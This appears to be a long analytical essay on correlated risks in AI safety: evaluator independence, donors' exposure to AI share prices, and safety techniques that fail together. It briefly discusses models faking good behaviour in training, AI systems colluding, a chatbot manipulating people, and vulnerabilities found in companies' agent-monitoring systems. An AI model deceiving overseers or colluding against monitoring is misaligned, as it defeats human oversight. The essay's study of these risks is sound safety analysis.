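METR can't dismiss the argument about appearances, because its own conflict-of-interest policy requires it to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment less if they knew every detail. Its published record is some evidence in its favour. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. But neither company had much reason to suppress findings that would help it fix its security, so a finding that could delay a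 profitable model would be a stronger test.

Outsiders can't check all of METR's work either. Anthropic removed commercially sensitive details from a METR report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter to a British parliamentary committee, White (2026) accepts on the company's behalf that removing these details makes the work hard to verify.

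Evaluators with no roots in effective altruism have other conflicts of interest. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and concedes that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A government body would avoid that conflict but could come under political pressure. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), the White House asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent.

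Others make a more openly political case. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), from the campaign group Foundation for Freedom Online, objects to the METR chief executive's views on open borders and compares AI safety experts with the people who policed social media. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) accuses groups that warn about AI of relying on Anthropic's allies. A shared donor makes this accusation easy to repeat about other groups, though it does not show that Anthropic controls the groups or that their warnings are wrong.

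### Which bets would suffer together?

The ratings in this table are analysis, not measurements. They depend on how much each type of AI safety bet needs the goodwill of people who may judge the movement as a whole.

| AI safety bet | What it needs from outsiders | Likely exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Policy advice | Officials who are willing to listen | High |
| Careers in government | Employers who accept a candidate's past ties | High |
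| Confidential evaluations | Trust in results that few people can check | High |
| Recruitment and training | Newcomers who are willing to join | Medium |
| Work by groups with other roots | A reputation separate from the movement's | Low to medium |
| Published technical results | Readers who can check the methods | Low |

Policy advice and government careers would probably suffer together, because the same officials decide whom to meet and whom to hire. The harm may also depend on who is in power. In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities described effective altruism to people who hadn't heard of it, and 67% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans responded positively. Replacing one evaluator with another would not help much if both had the same donors and social ties. Bak-Coleman considers a few of the forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, to be exceptions.

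Recruitment gets a lower rating because students hardly noticed FTX, but nobody has published comparable data since the White House campaign began. Training programmes also have visible links to the movement's donors. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, reports on its *Financial Transparency* page that it received about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025.

A technical result is better protected if other people can reproduce it. Coefficient Giving gave $2.7 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. Critics may distrust the donor, but they can compare the tracker with other evidence. Publication does less to protect a result's influence, since officials can ignore a correct finding if they dislike its source.

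Groups with roots outside the movement are most valuable when only one group needs to succeed. Suppose three advocacy groups linked to effective altruism each have an independent 30% chance of persuading a key official, but there is a 20% chance of a political attack that would make all three fail. The chance that at least one succeeds is 53%. Replacing one of them with a group that also has a 30% chance, but that the attack wouldn't affect, raises this to 59%.

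Real attacks may also hit groups outside the movement. Trump called the danger itself a hoax, which would discredit anyone who warns about it, and the Foundation for Freedom Online also targets experts who came from disinformation research. If the attack in the example also hit the new group half the time, the chance of success would be 56%, and about half the benefit of the group's separate origins would be lost.

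## When AI progress or AI share prices turn sharply

A sudden downturn in AI could cut donations to AI safety and discredit the field's warnings at the same time. Many of the field's donors own shares in AI companies, and what their money can achieve depends partly on how fast AI advances. Their exposure became easier to measure in November 2026, when Anthropic went public.

### Pledged, transferred and spendable money

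Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). By comparison, Manifund's forecasts for AI safety funders in 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion. But the founders can give to any cause, and their pledges are apparently not legally binding.

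The pledge is one of several large holdings, and they are at different stages on the way to becoming grants.

| Holding | Approximate value | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the Anthropic founders' shares | $112 billion at the listing price | Pledged |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion at the listing price | Committed to a fund that Anthropic owns |
| Anthropic employees' shares | $232 billion, only part of it for charity | Mostly locked until spring 2027 |
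| Tuna and Moskovitz's Anthropic shares | Unknown | Transferred to a nonprofit |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% of OpenAI | $130–220 billion | Owned by a nonprofit, but not in cash |

The Public Benefit Fund is to receive 5% of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not an independent charity. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, and the announcement gives AI's effect on workers as one example. It cannot use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic's own safety research will stay inside the company, so the fund could become very large without giving much to independent AI safety groups.

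The fund's design also increases its exposure to Anthropic's success. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. After the first such rise, the fund could own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, which would make its holding 2.1 times as valuable.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts their equity at $232 billion, which may include the founders' shares. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The company matches their gifts with more of its own shares, and Olson reports that a programme for early employees added three shares for every one donated. A gift of $1 million in shares could become $4 million, all still in Anthropic shares. If the price halved before the charity sold them,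 it would have $2 million.

Coefficient Giving's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their early stake in Anthropic to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson. The nonprofit's name is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is the donors' foundation, Good Ventures, and they don't know how much of Coefficient Giving's future budget depends on Anthropic.

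The OpenAI Foundation already owns its stake, but the stake's value is less certain because OpenAI had not listed its shares when Anthropic did. Olson puts it at about $130 billion, while a forum estimate that assumes a later valuation of OpenAI gives about $220 billion. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which is only 0.2% of even the lower estimate. The foundation could keep giving that much after a severe crash if it had enough cash or could sell some shares.

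Anthropic's price has already moved a long way. The next table applies each price to the founders' pledge.

| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, listing price | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| 3 December | $121 | $163 billion |

The first closing price comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), the second from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), and the last price from a German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026). Between 24 November and 3 December the pledge gained about $53 billion on paper, about 30 times what Manifund's funders expect to give to AI safety in all of 2026, but charities could not spend any of that gain.

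Some charities are preparing to grow anyway. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised investment for a larger supply of the mobile phones its recipients need. Such preparations are easy to reverse, unlike starting an organisation or changing careers. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum recalls that many people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations when the FTX Future Fund appeared, then had to compete for much scarcer money a few months later.

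### Todd's argument about a crash

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, warned in 2024 that a crash in AI shares could hurt AI safety in several ways at once. Other shares and crypto would probably be falling too, so even donors who owned more than AI shares could see their capital halve. He expected grants to become harder to get, though probably not as hard as after FTX failed.

People who had warned about AI might also look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble. New laws could be harder to pass for some years because there would be less sense of urgency. Todd thought these problems could make each other worse, because cancelled projects and hostile press coverage would damage morale, and low morale would lead to quarrels and more bad press.

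He did not think such a reaction would be rational. A 50% fall in AI share prices might add a couple of years to his own forecast of when AI would transform the world, but it would hardly change how much he thought people should spend on making AI safe. The extra years would partly make up for the lost money, since researchers and governments would have longer to prepare.

This compensation depends on why prices fall. Todd thought a crash could happen while AI kept improving, for example if companies were slow to adopt it and AI revenue failed to double in a year. Donors would then lose money without the field gaining any time. He used option prices to estimate a 15% chance that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would lose more than half their value within a year. A commenter using another measure from the options market got about 5%.

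Nvidia came close to such a fall in autumn 2026. Its shares fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, according to a chart in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Over the same period, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 11.6%.

The reported causes had little to do with any slowdown in AI's abilities. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, mentions a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, the debt behind new data centres, and the coming change in Congress. On 4 December, AI shares fell again, with Nvidia losing another 7.8%, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks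 sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The revenue news resembles the trigger Todd had in mind.

His assumption that other investments would fall too has held up less well. The Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that, an hour before the market closed on 4 December, more shares in the S&P 500 had risen than fallen. US government bonds also gained, partly because of a weak jobs report. A donor with a broad mix of shares and bonds would have lost much less than one who held only AI companies.

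Anthropic's shares slid along with Nvidia's on 20 November, but then rose 46% in the five days to 3 December. The shares that matter most to future AI safety donations may therefore depend as much on one company's prospects as on the whole industry's. Two weeks of trading is far too little to estimate a correlation, especially one that might change in a deeper crash.

It is also too soon to say whether the slump has reduced grants. It can't have caused the White House campaign against effective altruism, which began in September, before Nvidia's fall. Events in Congress may have contributed to the slump, since one of investors' worries was that candidates who had opposed data centres were about to take power. If share prices fall because investors expect stricter laws, donors lose money just as policy campaigns become more likely to succeed.

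### Mission-correlated investing

Mission-correlated investing means investing to have more money in the situations where money does the most for one's cause. For AI safety, the usual suggestion is to own AI shares. If AI advances faster than expected, safety work becomes more urgent, and the shares will probably have risen.

Suppose that AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and that each dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good in the fast case and 1 in the slow case. A donor with $100 can buy bonds that will be worth $125 either way, or AI shares that will be worth $200 if progress is fast and $50 if it is slow. The expected amount of money is $125 for both, but the expected good differs:

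bonds: (125 × 3 + 125 × 1) / 2 = 250 units

AI shares: (200 × 3 + 50 × 1) / 2 = 325 units

The shares do 30% more good because they pay most when money is most useful. In general,

expected good = expected money × expected good per dollar + covariance of the two

The covariance can also be negative. If each dollar did 1 unit of good when the shares were high and 3 when they had crashed, the same shares would produce 175 units, 30% less than the bonds.

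*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a forum question, suggests that AI safety donors are closer to this second case. It argues that donations are most needed if advanced AI goes badly, and that AI shares would probably crash in the same circumstances. The obvious objection is that AI shares are more likely to crash because the technology has disappointed people, in which case safety work would be less urgent. The post rejects this objection by citing technical evidence of AI's progress, without going into detail.

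The disagreement is about what usually makes AI shares fall. A disaster would make money more valuable, and a technical dead end would make it less valuable. The slump of autumn 2026 fits neither case, because a scandal, debt and politics could lower prices and leave donors with less to give without changing the need for safety work much.

A favourable correlation helps only if the money arrives in time. If AI advanced dramatically during the winter, Anthropic's employees might become much richer without being able to sell most of their shares. Grantmakers would then need months to find good projects. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". To benefit from fast progress, donors would have to sell some shares as prices rose and have projects ready to fund.

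Forum estimates published after FTX's collapse tried to put numbers on these effects. They calculate a "mission-correlated return", which is an annual gain or loss in expected good on top of the ordinary financial return:

mission-correlated return = correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of good per dollar

Volatility here is the standard deviation over a year, and good per dollar is measured relative to its average.

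| Investment | Central estimate | Range | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A risky company that dominates the movement's wealth | −10% a year | −24% to −2% | The company makes up 30% of all the movement's wealth |
| AI shares held by AI safety funders | +1% a year | 0.4% to 3% | Correlation of 0.3 between the shares and good per dollar |

The first figure is negative because each dollar does more good when other donors have less to give, as after FTX failed. Someone who holds shares in the same risky company as the other donors will be poor at those times. The second figure is positive because it rests on the assumption that faster AI progress makes safety work more cost-effective. Both effects are large enough to matter beside ordinary expected returns of 0–15% a year, but according to the forum post, the figures should not be taken literally because they are based on little research.

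The two estimates described different holdings in 2022, but Anthropic's shares may now fit both. If the founders keep their pledges and give much of the money to causes the movement supports, Anthropic will probably account for more than 30% of the movement's wealth. On the forum's figures, a donor who bought more of these shares would lose far more from owning what other donors already own than they would gain from having more money when AI moved fast. This conclusion is weaker for donors who support only AI safety, since much of the Anthropic money may go to other causes.

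Another objection is that donors who own AI shares have a reason to oppose limits on AI companies. They could put the shares in a charitable fund, as Tuna and Moskovitz did with their stake, but they might still want the shares to rise so they could give more. One commenter on Todd's argument therefore urged donors to sell. Another asked how much harm this bias would do compared with the good from extra donations.

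Todd, who had about half of his share investments in AI companies, said he was worried about this bias too, but he thought selling could be very expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% to 50% of the stock market's value, donors who had stayed out would miss that growth when they might need the money most. Selling also wouldn't stop people from calling safety advocates alarmists after a crash.

### Four ways events could turn

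Acceleration, a market crash, a technical slowdown and a serious accident would affect AI safety bets differently. The table compares each outcome with a continuation of recent trends, based on analysis rather than measurement.

| Event | Donations | Long research programmes | Short-term technical work | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid acceleration | Gain, after a delay | Lose | Gain | Mixed |
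| Share crash, no slowdown | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose |
| Real slowdown | Lose | Mixed, may gain | Mixed, may lose | Lose |
| Serious AI incident | Uncertain, may lose | Mixed | Gain | Gain |

#### Rapid acceleration

Faster progress would make many AI donors richer, but long research programmes might not finish in time. Techniques may also stop working as models become more capable. Legislators might feel more urgency, but they would have less time to write laws and would be regulating a technology that kept changing.

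Some researchers have already shortened their plans. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how AI models work internally, turned from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says that a complete explanation has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have become practical. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The change is only partial evidence that faster AI progress is shortening research plans, because the team might have given up on a complete explanation even if AI were advancing slowly. But the 18-month limit does rule out work that would produce results only later.

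Long and short programmes can hedge each other. In an invented example, AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. A long programme has no chance of success if progress is fast and a 40% chance if it is slow. A short one has a 30% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, because its methods may be out of date by the time they are needed. Overall, each has a 20% chance. For any given speed of progress, the programmes succeed or fail independently.

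| Two programmes funded | At least one succeeds, fast progress | At least one succeeds, slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long | 0% | 64% | 32% |
| Two short | 51% | 19% | 35% |
| One of each | 30% | 46% | 38% |

If one success is enough, funding one of each is best, even though every row has the same expected number of successes. A field that moved all its money to 18-month projects would lose this protection against slow progress.

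Fast progress would not make every donor richer either. On 3 December, while Anthropic's shares reached a record close, bitcoin fell 13.65% within 24 hours, according to headlines on the page of *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet 每日经济新闻. Another headline there was about whether AI could break bitcoin. This is weak evidence of what caused the fall, but it suggests how AI progress could hurt donors whose wealth is in crypto, such as Jed McCaleb, who funds the Navigation Fund.

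#### A crash without a slowdown

This is the only event in the table with no gains, because donors would have less money while the dangers stayed as close. It would affect organisations at different times. A funder with large reserves could pay its grants for years, as Open Philanthropy did in 2022, whereas an employee who had planned to give away shares in the spring might give less.

Safety research inside AI companies could suffer from the same crash. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to Tangermann, and might find it harder to raise money if its share price collapsed. The $81 billion from its listing would cover nearly two more years of losses at that rate. The money might last longer, because reported losses can include non-cash costs. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes one such charge, for charitable giving. Still, an independent research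 group funded by Anthropic donors and a safety team at Anthropic both depend on the value of one company, so they are less separate than they look.

#### A real slowdown

If AI progress slowed, donors would probably lose money here too, but long research programmes would have more time. Whether a programme gained overall would depend on how long its existing funding would last. A six-year programme with six years of money in the bank would clearly benefit, while one that had to raise funds every year might close before it could use the extra time.

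Short-term work would lose some of its urgency, though existing models would still need safeguards. Legislation would probably suffer most, for the reason Todd gave. A law's supporters could reduce this risk by citing harms from current AI systems as well as forecasts, so that their case would still hold if the forecasts proved too early.

#### A serious AI incident

An accident or attack involving AI would probably make governments more willing to act and increase demand for practical safeguards. It could also lower AI share prices, particularly if people expected strict new rules. Anthropic warned investors in its listing document that AI might pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

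Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive on 3 December over the suspected diversion of the company's chips to China. Nvidia's shares fell heavily the next day, though the news about OpenAI also contributed. The comparison is only partial, because the questioning concerned national security rather than unsafe AI, but it shows how political attention to an AI company can rise while its shares fall.

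Legislation could therefore have a better chance of passing just as donations fall, but advocates can use that chance only if they can still pay their staff. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund couldn't use its shares for lobbying, and individual donors with Anthropic shares might have less to give. If Anthropic itself had caused the incident, support from those donors might also embarrass the advocates. Groups that hope to use such a moment would be safer holding some cash from donors whose wealth does not depend on AI shares.

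## Safety techniques that fail for the same reason

Secure funding and plenty of time would not make AI safe if all the available safety techniques had the same weakness. AI companies increasingly rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to this idea when they describe their approach to safety. Like other kinds of diversification, defence in depth protects less when failures have a common cause. The same problem affects a donor who funds research on several techniques in the hope that one will work.

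Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, where a disaster happens only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, the chance is one in ten, the same as with a single safeguard.

### What a small shared cause can do

Engineers have a simple model for cases between these extremes. They use the term "common cause failure" for an event in which one cause disables several components. The nuclear industry led the way in studying such failures, with a first guideline in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta-factor model attributes a fraction β of each component's failures to a shared cause and the rest to causes that affect only that component. It assumes that the shared cause disables every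 component at once, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, explains. For n safeguards that each fail with probability p,

chance that all fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The table applies this formula to safeguards that each fail 10% of the time.

| Share of failures with a shared cause | 2 safeguards | 3 safeguards | 10 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% | 0.00000001% |
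| 1% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, all ten fail together about 1% of the time. That is a hundred million times as often as if they were independent. Going from three safeguards to ten makes almost no difference to the chance that they all fail, but cutting the shared failures from a tenth to a hundredth of the total makes that chance about ten times smaller. Comparing the safeguards in pairs could easily miss the problem, because the correlation between any two is only about 0.09.

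The model is crude, since a real shared cause might disable six safeguards and leave four working. The figure of one tenth is also illustrative, not an estimate for AI.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

To find out where AI safeguards might have common causes of failure, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave safely:

- Training on human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common.
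- Training on AI feedback: an AI model does the rating, guided by rules that people have written.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which should learn to do better than its supervisor.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
- Representation engineering: researchers find the internal activity that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken it.
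- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, a stronger AI learns from the combined result, and the process repeats.

They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail. One of these, emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In the table, "yes" means Dung and Mai think the technique could fail under that condition, and a question mark means they find this unclear.

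| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
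| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safe behaviour in training doesn't carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses. All three use a supervisor's judgement of what is good to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from huge amounts of data. A model that had learned to fake good behaviour could fool a person, another AI or a weaker supervisor. All three also work less well when the task is too hard for the supervisor to judge. The only difference in the table is that human feedback doesn't involve a second AI system that could collude with the first. A donor who funded one research group for each technique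 would therefore gain little extra protection against these weaknesses, although the techniques may differ in narrower ways.

These ratings are judgements based on argument and earlier research, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so two techniques with the same "yes" won't necessarily fail together. For example, if models did learn to fake good behaviour and two techniques each had an independent 30% chance of failing as a result, both would fail 9% of the time. The table shows shared exposure, but not how strong the correlation is or how likely each condition is.

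The paper's table and text disagree in places. The table doesn't list faked behaviour or collusion as weaknesses of iterated amplification, but the text says it may be prone to both. That would raise its number of weaknesses from two to four, almost as many as human feedback has. The table marks as unclear whether Scientist AI would fail under extreme or sudden gains in ability. The text counts this as a weakness, partly because a superintelligent chatbot might manipulate people even if it had no goals at first. These differences matter because Dung and Mai single out these two techniques as having the fewest weaknesses.

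The case for Scientist AI is stronger, and Dung and Mai consider it the more practical of the two. They expect it to be much less capable than ordinary AI for the foreseeable future, so private companies would be reluctant to build it. They therefore suggest publicly funded projects and political action to make developers more willing to make sacrifices for safety. They also want more research on whether safe behaviour carries over from training to new situations, because this problem affects every technique in the table except Scientist AI.

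Another recommendation is to try combining debate with representation engineering, because at least one of the two should keep working under six of the seven conditions in the table. But under five of those six, only one should, so the pair would cover many dangers without providing a backup against most of them. It is also still unclear whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If we add one that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first also fails, both will fail 5% of the time. If we instead add one that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail 3% of the time. The less reliable addition is better, provided that one working safeguard is enough.

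Safety techniques that sound different can work in much the same way. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, and unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from it. Researchers had proposed unlearning as a complement to refusal training, but later work found that the two had similar effects on a model. Goel and colleagues suggest that measuring such similarities could help grantmakers see whether the approaches they fund really differ.

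### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get independent safeguards by having several teams write the same program. A computer would run all the versions and take a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students produced 27 programs, each of which had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began.

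In a million further tests, 23 of the 27 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If they had failed independently, this would have happened about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reworks the figures. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

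About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For instance, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, some students tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The specification did not cause this, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If testing has the same effect on AI safeguards, those that have passed the same tests could be especially likely to share their remaining flaws.

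Supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had used one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and had concluded only that voting might protect less than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't confirm independence where failures must be extremely rare. If Dung and Mai's ten safeguards failed independently, for example, it would take about ten billion trials to see a single joint failure.

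Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They combined 23 models from several companies with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

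Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. Much of the benefit of voting therefore probably came from outvoting that program.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five came from the same model. Changing the instructions given to the models made hardly any difference.

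The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest numbers a problem allowed. This resembles the rise in correlations during financial crises, and some of the extra overlap may have a similar statistical explanation. The overlap score tends to rise with the number of tests, and about twice as many tests used extreme inputs as ordinary ones.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

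Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, also share mistakes when they answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models using two large collections of multiple-choice answers. The comparison covered only questions that both models got wrong, because two good models often agree simply by being right.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
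|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a low baseline for measuring this similarity, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even independent models would tend to choose them. But whatever the cause of the shared mistakes, one model can't be relied on to catch another's errors if it makes the same ones.

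Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. When they had nine models judge other models' answers, the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In an experiment on weak-to-strong generalisation, stronger models gained more from a weaker supervisor when the two made different mistakes. Shared errors could therefore weaken both training on AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation.

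Better models may not keep becoming more alike. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones. The studies used different tasks and measures, so either trend might not hold elsewhere.

Research from 2026 confirms that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better way to predict which models fail together. They measured how many patterns models shared by compressing the written answers of 38 models in pairs, much as a computer shrinks a file, then compared the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement on wrong answers than chance would produce, the average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086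 for the least similar. Choosing models with dissimilar patterns might roughly halve the excess agreement, but even the most different pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

Combining many similar models can add little. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors when they estimated unknown quantities. Under the formula for equal bets, 30 models with that correlation are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

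Forecasts seem even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But forecasters' errors can be highly correlated without a shared weakness. Two perfect forecasters would both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, and their errors would be identical whichever way it landed.

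A majority vote among models can do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of fifteen models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. The vote also weighted weaker models the same as the best one, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole gap.

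### When AI models do the safety research

These shared errors matter more as AI models take over parts of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set up teams of five AI agents to find training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in other models. Every agent ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems for which experienced human researchers had submitted ideas, although the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

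Claude Opus 4.8 also checked the agents' code for cheating before each method could run, so a blind spot in that model could affect both the research and the check. The variety of the agents' ideas stayed level or fell slightly over time, even as their scores improved. But the study had safeguards that didn't depend on the model's judgement. Each problem had a test that the agents never saw, and their top methods improved results on that test for all ten problems.

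Many questions in AI safety have no such test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, considers how developers might decide whether a new model is safe to use. They would probably combine many studies, each with some uncertainty. If AI agents with the same training did most of that work, the studies could share errors, and developers who treated them as independent would be too confident. Human researchers share biases too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more closely correlated, and its large volume to make the correlations harder to spot.

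Treating studies as independent when they share a flaw can make a model look much safer than the evidence supports. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous, and three studies then find it safe. Each study would always pass a safe model, but would also pass a dangerous one 20% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.8%. If all three depend on the same flawed assumption and would therefore make the same mistake, it falls only to 17%. Checking the studies one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each study's 20% error rate is correct in both cases.

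Research groups with separate donors and staff could still make the same mistake if they used the same AI model to design their experiments and check the results. Switching to another company's model for the checks may not solve this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the model it was checking than a checker from the same family did. Checking improved results by 10 percentage points in the arrangement where the errors overlapped least and by 3 points where they overlapped most. With only six arrangements, this is weak evidence of a general rule, but it suggests that researchers should compare the models' mistakes before relying on one to check another.

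## Ways to reduce joint failure and their costs

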